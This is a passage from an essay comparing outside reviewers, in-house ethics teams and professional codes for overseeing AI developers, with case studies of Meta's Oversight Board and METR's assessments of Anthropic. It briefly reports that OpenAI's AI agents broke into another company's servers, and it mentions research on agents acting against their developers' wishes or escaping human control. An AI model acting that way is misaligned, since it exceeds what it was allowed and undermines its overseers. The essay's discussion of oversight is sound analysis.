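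Both studies rely on what ethics workers said about their own influence. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. These refusals could have biased the findings in either direction, since contented employees may have seen no reason to talk and those with the worst stories may have been afraid to. Companies do not necessarily listen to outsiders more. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% said they had made recommendations that the organisation did not carry out.

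### Losing the job

In-house ethics workers depend on managers for their jobs as well as their influence. Ahlawat and colleagues held their interviews between February and July 2023, after repeated lay-offs on AI ethics teams. One interviewee said that such a team's work could "be wiped out overnight". Several interviewees had already lost their jobs, and others lost theirs afterwards. At one company, a senior ethics employee had gone and someone else was continuing part of the work as a volunteer.

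These lay-offs show that companies regarded ethics staff as an expense they could do without. They don't prove that companies wanted to silence critics, since cost-cutting affects many departments. An outside reviewer who loses a contract usually has other clients and takes what she has learned to them. When a company lays off an in-house team, it loses the people who remember why it rejected earlier projects.

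Individuals take risks when they object. An ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave left the company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to have to blow the whistle on a product one day, and realised that nothing would protect him if he did. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines, as an example of the risk for people from marginalised groups. She was one of the Google researchers who had proposed the five-stage internal audit.

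OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 raised the same problem, although they worked on safety rather than in an ethics team. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that it had investigated Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni and found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

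OpenAI's statement came after the three had posted their own account in a letter to its safety oversight groups. OpenAI had brought in METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

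Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, and the three may not know everything the investigation found. Even on OpenAI's account, the company decided by itself whether its employees had said too much to an outside investigator. Employees who answer an evaluator's awkward questions can lose their careers, a greater loss than the contract the evaluator may lose by asking too many. If employees become afraid to answer, the evaluator learns less, and the researchers said they feared that the company's handling of their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

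### Do outside reviewers weaken employees' own judgement?

Morley and colleagues object to leaving ethics entirely to outsiders because employees may then stop thinking about it. This objection is worth taking seriously because people get better at noticing ethical problems with practice, and a team that hands those problems to a reviewer gets less practice. An engineer may also feel less responsible for a product once somebody else has approved it.

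The second worry is that developers may feel less responsible after an outside review, even though they remain responsible either way. Morley and colleagues quote a similar point about software tools, that delegating a task to a technology does not remove the responsibility for it. But an engineer who doesn't feel that responsibility may still build something harmful.

The best evidence for the objection comes from inside companies. Ali and colleagues describe some product teams that treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to pass all of it to the ethics workers, who understood the product less well than its builders did. Since those ethics workers were fellow employees, the problem seems to come from having a specialist at all, whether in-house or external. Outsiders might make it worse, because engineers see them less often and may take their reports as a final verdict. A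 company with no ethics specialists would avoid the problem, but its engineers would have nobody to ask about ethical questions.

Employees' judgement matters whatever an outside reviewer does, because they make most decisions without her. Suppose the hiring-software team makes 20 design decisions a week, or about 1,000 a year, and the reviewer visits four times a year and discusses ten decisions each time. She would see about 4% of the team's decisions, and employees would choose which ones to bring to her.

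The usual reply is that a company can have both in-house and outside review. Stanford's researchers, for example, had to write their own statement of risks before the panel commented. A reviewer could likewise ask the team for its own analysis and read it before sharing hers.

This takes more of the developer's time than sending the files to a consultant, and a team close to its deadline may write whatever will satisfy the reviewer. She could check whether the team is relying on her to find problems by recording who first noticed each one. If employees spotted 12 of the 20 problems in the first year and only 4 of 20 in the third, they may have stopped looking. But the later problems might have been harder to spot, so she would also need to read through them.

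### What a professional code requires

A code of conduct is meant to directly guide the judgement of the people doing the work. The best-known one in computing is from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which adopted a code in 1972. Its 2018 revision was the first since 1992. ACM (2018) addresses the code to professionals, students, teachers and anyone else who uses computing "in an impactful way". It requires them to treat the public good as the primary consideration, and it serves as a basis for action against violators.

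Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) highlights one of the code's more demanding provisions, under which companies and individual employees should reduce the ill effects of the technology they release and, where they can't, refrain from marketing some products. The code of the IEEE, another large professional association, similarly puts the public's safety, health and welfare first.

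Under the ACM code, the five founders should consider not selling the software if they could not stop customers from shutting out people with career breaks. They could not use the code to decide whether equal error rates were fairer than equal shortlisting. According to ACM's booklet on the code, ACM did not intend it as a complete list of choices, and it runs a blog called "Ask an Ethicist" to which people can send their dilemmas. The blog provides free outside advice on a small scale.

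### Does reading the code change decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code in the United States on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Everyone read about an imaginary company that had just hired them as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text.

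All the participants then read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and, for each one, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers had adapted seven of the problems from an online forum for programmers and four from an earlier study of business students. In one problem, which resembled a real dispute over self-driving cars, participants could either copy company data to a personal drive so that they could work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay late, both in the group that had seen the code and in the group that hadn't.

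The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One decision resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to behave differently during pollution tests. Of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 43% were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 38% of those who had not. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the code of ethics helped.

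The experiment compared groups of only 49 and 56 people. When opinion is evenly split, a comparison of that size is more likely than not to miss a true difference of less than about 19 percentage points. The comparison group had also just read that its new employer valued strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to a general reminder about ethics. A code might still be better than saying nothing about ethics. Participants said what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work, and they read the code once, with no training or prospect of punishment.

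Still, most developers probably read a code once and carry on, if they read one at all. Only 39 of the 105 professionals had known that ACM had a code.

McNamara and colleagues did find that answers differed between students who recognised the Volkswagen story and those who did not mention it. None of the 19 who recognised it would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it. The researchers suggest that developers may learn more from well-known cases than from general rules. However, the study did not control which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow such news may care more about ethics to begin with. A proper test would be easy to run by giving half of a new group the story and the other half the code.

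The evidence on codes in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues list several studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and others that found no effect. How organisations use their codes may explain the difference. A review of many such studies, cited in Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that a code did have an effect when the organisation made it part of its culture and enforced it.

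### Why codes work better in medicine

The medical profession takes its codes seriously, and AI developers borrowed four of their five usual principles from it. Mittelstadt argues that they did not and could not borrow the conditions that make those principles work, and he names four differences between medicine and AI development.

- **Shared aims and duties to clients:** doctors disagree about treatment, but they and their patients both want the patient to get better, and the law obliges doctors to act in the patient's interests. A developer's main duty is to the company. Nobody in AI has the place of the patient, whose interests come first.
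- **A professional history:** doctors have revised their standards over centuries, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such account of what a good practitioner does.
- **Tested methods:** hospitals have ethics committees, policies and precedents for turning a principle into a decision. Most methods for building values into software have been tried out in universities, which have more patience for them than companies do.
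- **Sanctions:** a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. ACM and the IEEE can expel a member, who can then go on writing software as before.

Hospitals also face financial pressure, and drug companies develop many treatments for profit. Mittelstadt argues that they do so under strict rules that protect patients, and that AI had no comparable set of rules in 2019. New York later passed a law on hiring tools, but it does not bind the people who write the software.

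The first difference seems the hardest to remove. With time, AI developers could build a history and tested methods, and a government could create sanctions. But the founders would still sell to employers while their software judged applicants, who want different things from employers. A duty to the client protects patients in medicine, but here it would protect the employer. A code for hiring software would have to give developers a duty to people who are not their clients, as the ACM code does by putting the public good first.

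Medicine is also a flattering comparison, and Mittelstadt acknowledges that even its standards have not prevented all negligence or unethical research. Engineering might be a fairer test for AI because it is a newer profession whose members mostly work for companies, and the Volkswagen case there isn't encouraging.

### Codes as grounds for refusal

A code may be useful even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion, because many people already know that a request is wrong but lack a respectable way to refuse it. The Conversation's *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives* mentions a young programmer who said the new ACM code gave them an answer for the next time their boss made an improper request. The experiment by McNamara and colleagues could not detect this benefit because its participants were not dealing with a boss.

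An employee's refusal has limited effect if the manager can ask someone else. If four in ten developers would write cheating software, a manager who asks three developers has about a 78% chance of finding one who will. Some Volkswagen engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities, and the company sold cars with cheating software.

Licensing would change this, because the next developer would have as much to lose as the first. Mittelstadt finds it odd that governments license people who provide important public services but not the people who build systems to advise or replace them. He suggests starting with developers of high-risk or public systems, such as face recognition for the police. The argument is strongest for AI that does the work of doctors or other licensed professionals, and weaker for hiring software, because recruiters don't generally need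 a licence.

Licensing has practical problems too. Large teams in several countries build these systems, so it is often impossible to trace a fault to one person. One solution would be to require a single licensed person to approve each high-risk product, as a licensed engineer may have to approve the plans for a bridge. That person would need the power to delay a launch, because otherwise the role would only give the company someone to blame. Mittelstadt himself thought in 2019 that strong professional sanctions were unlikely to arrive soon, since earlier proposals to license computing professionals had made little progress.

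He also warns that codes can direct attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical companies. A developer who follows the ACM code may have no say in whether the company sells the product. This is a good reason not to treat a code as a substitute for reviewing the company.

### How the three compare

The table describes the usual case, and particular arrangements can be better or worse.

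| | Outside review | In-house team | Professional code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Usually the best, though product teams can withhold it | Gives no new access, but the people it binds know the product |
| Independence | Depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer | Low, because managers control jobs and budgets | Outsiders write it, but employees apply it |
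| Timing | At intervals, and often late | From the first plans, if anyone consults the team | Whenever a developer thinks of it |
| Sanctions | Publicity or resignation, if the contract allows | Sometimes a veto over a release, usually only persuasion | Expulsion from the association |
| Cost | From a few hours' advice to about 2,000 person-hours for AstraZeneca's audit | Salaries every year | Almost nothing, unless the company trains people and enforces it |
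| When budgets shrink | The contract may end, but the reviewer keeps her other clients | The company may close the team and lose its knowledge | The text survives, but training may not |

A five-person start-up can't afford an ethics team, since even one full-time ethics employee would be a sixth of the enlarged company. It could instead make one founder responsible and give her half a day a week, which is 2% of the company's working time. Between an outside reviewer's visits, she would keep the record of decisions and notice when a plan changes. But she wants the product to sell and probably knows little about the people it might harm. A few hours of outside review each quarter would help with both problems.

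A professional code helps start-up founders less than it helps employees, because founders have no boss whose instructions they might need to refuse. It may help them turn down a customer or an investor, as some of Digital Catapult's start-ups wanted to do, and it gives their first employees a standard that the founders didn't write. Adopting a code costs almost nothing, so founders may as well do it, provided they don't mistake it for a review.

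An in-house team is hard to replace at a large laboratory, because thousands of employees make too many decisions for an outside reviewer to follow, and someone has to be there when a project is still only an idea. But an in-house team lacks independence, and making it bigger won't change that. An outside reviewer can report a problem without risking a salary from the laboratory, and she can ask for things that employees have given up asking for. She will also work faster if the in-house team has kept good records, which Raji and colleagues expected outside auditors to use.

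Outside reviewers and in-house teams depend on each other most when an employee knows something the reviewer needs to hear. After the OpenAI dismissals, a careful employee at any laboratory might tell an outside evaluator as little as possible for fear of being fired. A laboratory could reduce that fear by setting written rules in advance on what staff may tell reviewers, and by letting someone other than their managers judge whether they have broken them. A professional code could support employees by requiring them to answer reviewers honestly, but an employee who loses a job for doing so needs more protection than the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) can give.

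## What would make an outside reviewer credible?

Outsiders can seldom repeat a reviewer's work, so they have to judge it by the terms she worked under. They most need to know how readily she would have approved a bad product. Suppose half of all hiring software treats applicants unfairly, and one reviewer approves 95% of the fair products and 90% of the unfair ones. Her approval raises the chance that a product is fair from 50% to only 51%. If another reviewer approves 90% of the fair products but only 20% of the unfair ones, his approval raises it to 82%.

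Nobody knows these rates for real reviewers. But a reviewer who approves an unfair product either missed the fault or had a reason to overlook it, and the terms of her work affect how likely each is.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is a detailed guide to choosing those terms. It covers a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources, and whether its decisions bind the company. The paper addresses the makers of the most powerful AI systems and focuses mainly on threats to many people's lives and safety, so it discusses the release of new models more than unfair hiring. It supports each option with examples and reasoning rather than a comparison of boards' results.

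### The board's job and legal form

A board could advise the company's directors, oversee releases, help with risk assessments, check how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles or hear from whistleblowers. The board's job affects the other design choices. Checking risk management, for example, takes expertise that most members of an ethics board lack and more time than part-time members have. Helping with risk assessments can also make other teams less thorough if they expect the board to catch what they miss.

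A review board that hears from whistleblowers might ease the fear that OpenAI's dismissals caused. An employee who takes a safety flaw to a journalist may spread dangerous details. A board under contract with the company can listen in confidence and take the concern to the directors. Schuett and colleagues find this promising but warn that it could easily make things worse. Employees have to know about the board and trust it, and at least one member needs experience with whistleblowing cases.

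An internal board gets information more easily, but managers can close it at any time. A separate legal entity that signs a contract with the company can enforce that contract. It can also work for several companies, which would build its expertise and make it less dependent on any one of them. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to this, because they would lose some control. For the same reason, a company that does agree gives outsiders better evidence of its intentions than a press release would.

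### Appointment and removal

Axon and Google appointed their first board members directly. Meta set up a committee to choose the first members of its Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram. Schuett and colleagues often favour a committee, because bad first appointments can make a board fail and whoever chooses the members should have enough time and knowledge. They would rather the board chose later members itself, since a company that fills every vacancy can gradually change the board's direction. But a board that picks its own members may keep choosing people like those it already has. Meta's board lets the public suggest candidates, which reduces this risk a little.

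The rules for removing board members matter at least as much. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only for a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and only by a special majority. A company should never be able to remove a member because of what they decided. Members of Meta's board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. A fixed term protects members from dismissal, but they may still be tempted to please whoever decides on renewal. A single longer term would avoid that, though the board would lose experienced people sooner.

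Staggered terms slow a takeover. If four of twelve seats fall vacant each year, a company that controlled every appointment would still need two rounds to replace a majority.

Announcements tend to focus on who the members are. Senior people may get information and directors' attention more easily, but a celebrity may mostly add glamour, and junior staff often do the work. How much time members spend on reviews is more informative than who they are. Axon's ethics board met officially twice a year, with other contact in between, which is enough to discuss a proposal but not to inspect many products.

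The founders of the hiring-software company could ask a public body or a trade association to name their two advisers, and agree that only that organization may dismiss them. Convening a committee to choose two people would be impractical.

### Who pays, and for how long

Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year, plus travel expenses and $5,000 for each meeting attended. A member who attended both official meetings would have earned $15,000. Schuett and colleagues report that members of Meta's board receive six-figure pay for part-time work, and consider unpaid service reasonable only for boards that do light work.

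They worry more about where the money comes from, because a company that pays its reviewers directly can threaten to withhold the next payment. One remedy is to have a third party assign and pay reviewers, as in Gujarat. The other main remedy is to pay years in advance through a trust. For its Oversight Board, Meta funds a trust, which funds a company that contracts with the board's members. Meta therefore can't stop that month's salaries if it dislikes a ruling.

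Such a trust protects reviewers only until the money runs out. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 the Oversight Board said Meta had added enough to fund it through 2028, according to Reuters (2026). The board did not disclose the new amount. Quartz (2026), citing Engadget, reported that Meta had transferred only half of the smaller portion of the 2028 money while the two sides discussed the board's future. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* adds that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, signalled further cuts, and told members it might stop paying after 2028. The board's staff were expecting more layoffs.

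Meta is still the trust's only contributor. An article in Just Security argues that this has not compromised the board's independence, but suggests an industry-wide fund modelled on the ones that paid to expand internet access. A board with many funders could more easily survive losing one.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes no money from AI companies. By its own account, it is funded mainly by donations and refuses those from employees of the leading AI companies. However, developers give it large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models, and it depends on them for access.

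### What it means for a decision to bind

A reviewer's advice becomes binding when the company signs a contract to follow it. The main example is Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. Meta must respond to the board's wider recommendations but need not carry them out.

If a company broke a contract that made its review board's decisions binding, the board could sue for damages but could not physically stop a launch. Schuett and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the company's directors may override the board if they reach the same voting majority that it did. Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against the drone pilot, so at least six of nine directors would have had to vote to override the decision. Such an override would at least force the directors to take responsibility by name.

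Voting rules can make a board powerless even if no one overrides it. If a board of twelve needs eight votes to object to a product and three members are away, eight of the remaining nine have to agree. Under Meta's rule, which counts only the members present, five would be enough. If only the company can call a meeting, the board may also have no chance to discuss a plan that the chief executive wants to announce next week.

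Meta could accept binding rulings partly because each concerned a post rather than its business. A ruling that barred a company from selling a chatbot would hurt its business far more, and Schuett and colleagues expect most companies to resist giving up that much power.

A duty to respond is weaker but may be easier to get. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the board's guidance led Meta to send more specific notices to users whose posts it removed after a government complained that the posts broke local law. Over one year, the share of these users who were notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These are Meta's figures, and Meta chose which successes to report. But a committee of the board tracks how the company responds to recommendations and publishes its own assessment, so readers can compare the two.

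### What Meta's board members want from AI companies

In 2026 people connected with the Oversight Board urged AI companies to learn from it. Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) draws on her experience as a board member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. On 1 October the board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

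Colleagues of Nossel's argue in Tech Policy Press for bodies that make specific decisions and publish reasoned opinions on whether a company is living up to its stated values. Each body would have a defined remit, a duty to act, and money that the company can't take back. Its members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. Its rules would separate binding decisions from recommendations, and the company would have to respond publicly to both. They also repeat Nossel's criticism that Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave, has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise the rights of Claude's users.

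Meta's own board does not meet one of these conditions, because its future funding depends on Meta's goodwill. Its members may have learned about this problem from experience, which makes the advice more believable. They also have an interest in the advice, since an AI company that took it might hire them. The board has tried to find work with AI companies, but Meta had not moved that process forward by May, according to Quartz.

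The conditions are better suited to a board that judges finished cases than to one that helps with design. A user can complain about a post that Meta has removed, and the board can compare the post with Meta's rules. But a rejected job applicant rarely knows that the software made a mistake, so someone with access to the company's data has to look for a pattern of mistakes.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

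A company can mislead a board without lying. It can emphasise the good results, deliver a document the night before a meeting, or bury the important page in a long appendix. Schuett and colleagues recommend combining several sources, including employees the board has come to trust. METR had an unusual chance to combine sources at Anthropic in 2026. It was studying one risk, that AI may speed up the development of more powerful AI, so its experience is evidence about access and publication, not ethical judgement.

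METR's staff assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took roughly 1,100 hours, equivalent to two and a half people working full time over that period, and about half as long as AstraZeneca's ethics audit. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

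Access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but nobody outside could have known how close the estimate was to two.

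METR's access was limited. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion. Of everything METR meant to examine, this was perhaps the closest to an ethical question, because it bears on what the company gives up for safety.

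METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting details that could help other developers go faster. The removed material included estimates of how much Anthropic's methods had improved and details of what might slow the company down. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

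That table shows readers roughly where the gaps are, but they still can't check the conclusion and have to trust METR, which itself considers this less than ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. The redacted material may well be commercially valuable. An earlier METR exercise, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, went better for readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where the text notes it, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. That exercise examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, and information about this may be less useful to a competitor than information about the speed of research.

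A right to edit can be harder for readers to judge than a right to redact. For a short evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 that September, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this process, but readers of the summary can't see which sentences changed.

The best evidence of METR's independence is what it has published despite these terms. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. Its objections included the size and framing of a staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.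 A captured reviewer would probably not have published either review. But neither shows what METR might have said if it had no access to lose, and METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

Redaction would damage an ethics review in a different way. Readers can reasonably rely on a trusted evaluator's measurement without seeing the data. But if a reviewer reports that an uneven shortlist is acceptable and the company deletes her reasons, readers can't assess her judgment, because people who disagree about fairness need the reasons more than the verdict. An ethics reviewer can often publish her reasons without revealing trade secrets. The hiring-software company could keep its code private and still let her publish how many men and women it shortlisted, what she thought of the gap and why.

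### Keeping the adviser and the auditor apart

A developer can use one reviewer for both advice and audit, use two separate reviewers, or use one organisation that assigns the two jobs to different people. A single reviewer may be reluctant to criticise her own advice, while a second reviewer costs more and has to learn the system.

For small conflicts, it can work to disclose the conflict and have a colleague who doesn't share it review the work. METR did this when a member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. The method is less convincing when the whole organisation gave the advice, since the colleague also has an interest in protecting the organisation's reputation.

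METR has a mild version of that problem. According to its website, it prototyped an approach in which developers plan stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. When METR reviews a company under such a policy, it can still report that the company broke the policy, but it may find it harder to say that the whole approach was a mistake. Reviewers with other views would be useful for questioning the approach.

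For the hiring software, the founders could keep their regular adviser and pay someone else to spend a day each year repeating a few of her tests and reading her reasons for the most important recommendations. A full second review would make more sense for a product that thousands of employers use.

### Standards, laws and pledges

Standards bodies and governments have started to set rules for outside review, mostly for technical questions. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, covers the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI. An auditor who meets the standard should be competent to check whether the five founders have and follow a procedure for considering applicants' interests, but the founders could pass that audit and still have made an unfair choice.

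The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, provides for independent outside evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions. That part of the code covers large-scale dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, so an evaluator could complete the work without considering whether a model screens job applicants fairly.

Britain has focused on the reviewers. In September 2025 its government published plans for an AI assurance profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need. This could keep out incompetent or dishonest assessors, but it would not give an honest one the authority to decide what applicants are owed.

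In the United States, a 2025 California law requires the largest developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any. New York City's law on hiring tools comes closer to an ethical question but sets no pass mark. Several AI companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Such a broad pledge is easy to keep. OpenAI presented the four assessors it signed up in November as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks that plausible.

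In 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed comparing audits by level of assurance, from a time-limited audit up to continuous checks meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The same idea can be applied to hiring software. At a low level, a reviewer would read the founders' own test results. At a higher level, she would run CVs of her own choosing, and at the highest she would monitor the shortlists that real employers receive. Each step would give her more confidence in the facts, but she would still have to judge whether equal error rates justify an uneven shortlist.

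Even for technical risks, the rules may be ahead of the methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Ethics reviewers agree even less about what they should measure. A reviewer can partly address this by publishing her criterion, and her reasons for choosing it, before she sees the results. Readers who reject the criterion will then at least know that she didn't pick it to suit the product.

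### Checks on a real announcement

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The eight questions below could be asked about any announced reviewer, and the answers here are about METR at Anthropic.

1. What is the reviewer judging? METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI. A favourable report would be no evidence that a model treats job applicants fairly.
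2. Who chose the reviewer, and who can end the arrangement? Anthropic chose METR. It has published criteria for evaluators, including expertise and independence, but it also decides who meets them. Gyges's objection that it could revoke METR's authority at any time applies here.
3. Who pays, and what else does the reviewer receive? METR takes no fee. It does receive free tokens and access that few other evaluators have.
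4. What can the reviewer see? EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. This is far more than most outside reviewers get.
5. What can the reviewer publish? METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The November report shows how much that can remove.
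6. Does the company have to act on the findings? Anthropic describes the evaluators' role as sharing evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk. That allows the public to put pressure on the company, but it isn't a power to stop a release.
7. Is the reviewer judging its own advice? To a small extent, because METR helped to develop the general approach behind many companies' safety policies.
8. Has the reviewer published anything the company would rather it hadn't? Yes, in May 2026, and again three weeks after the announcement.

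METR does well on pay, access and its record of criticism, but less well on appointment, redaction and power. A reader might reasonably believe what it reports about the risks it studied and infer nothing from its silence on a subject.

The same announcement names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and the questions need to be answered separately for each. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. For a large consultancy, the third question would therefore have to cover any other business it does with Anthropic, as well as the evaluation fee.
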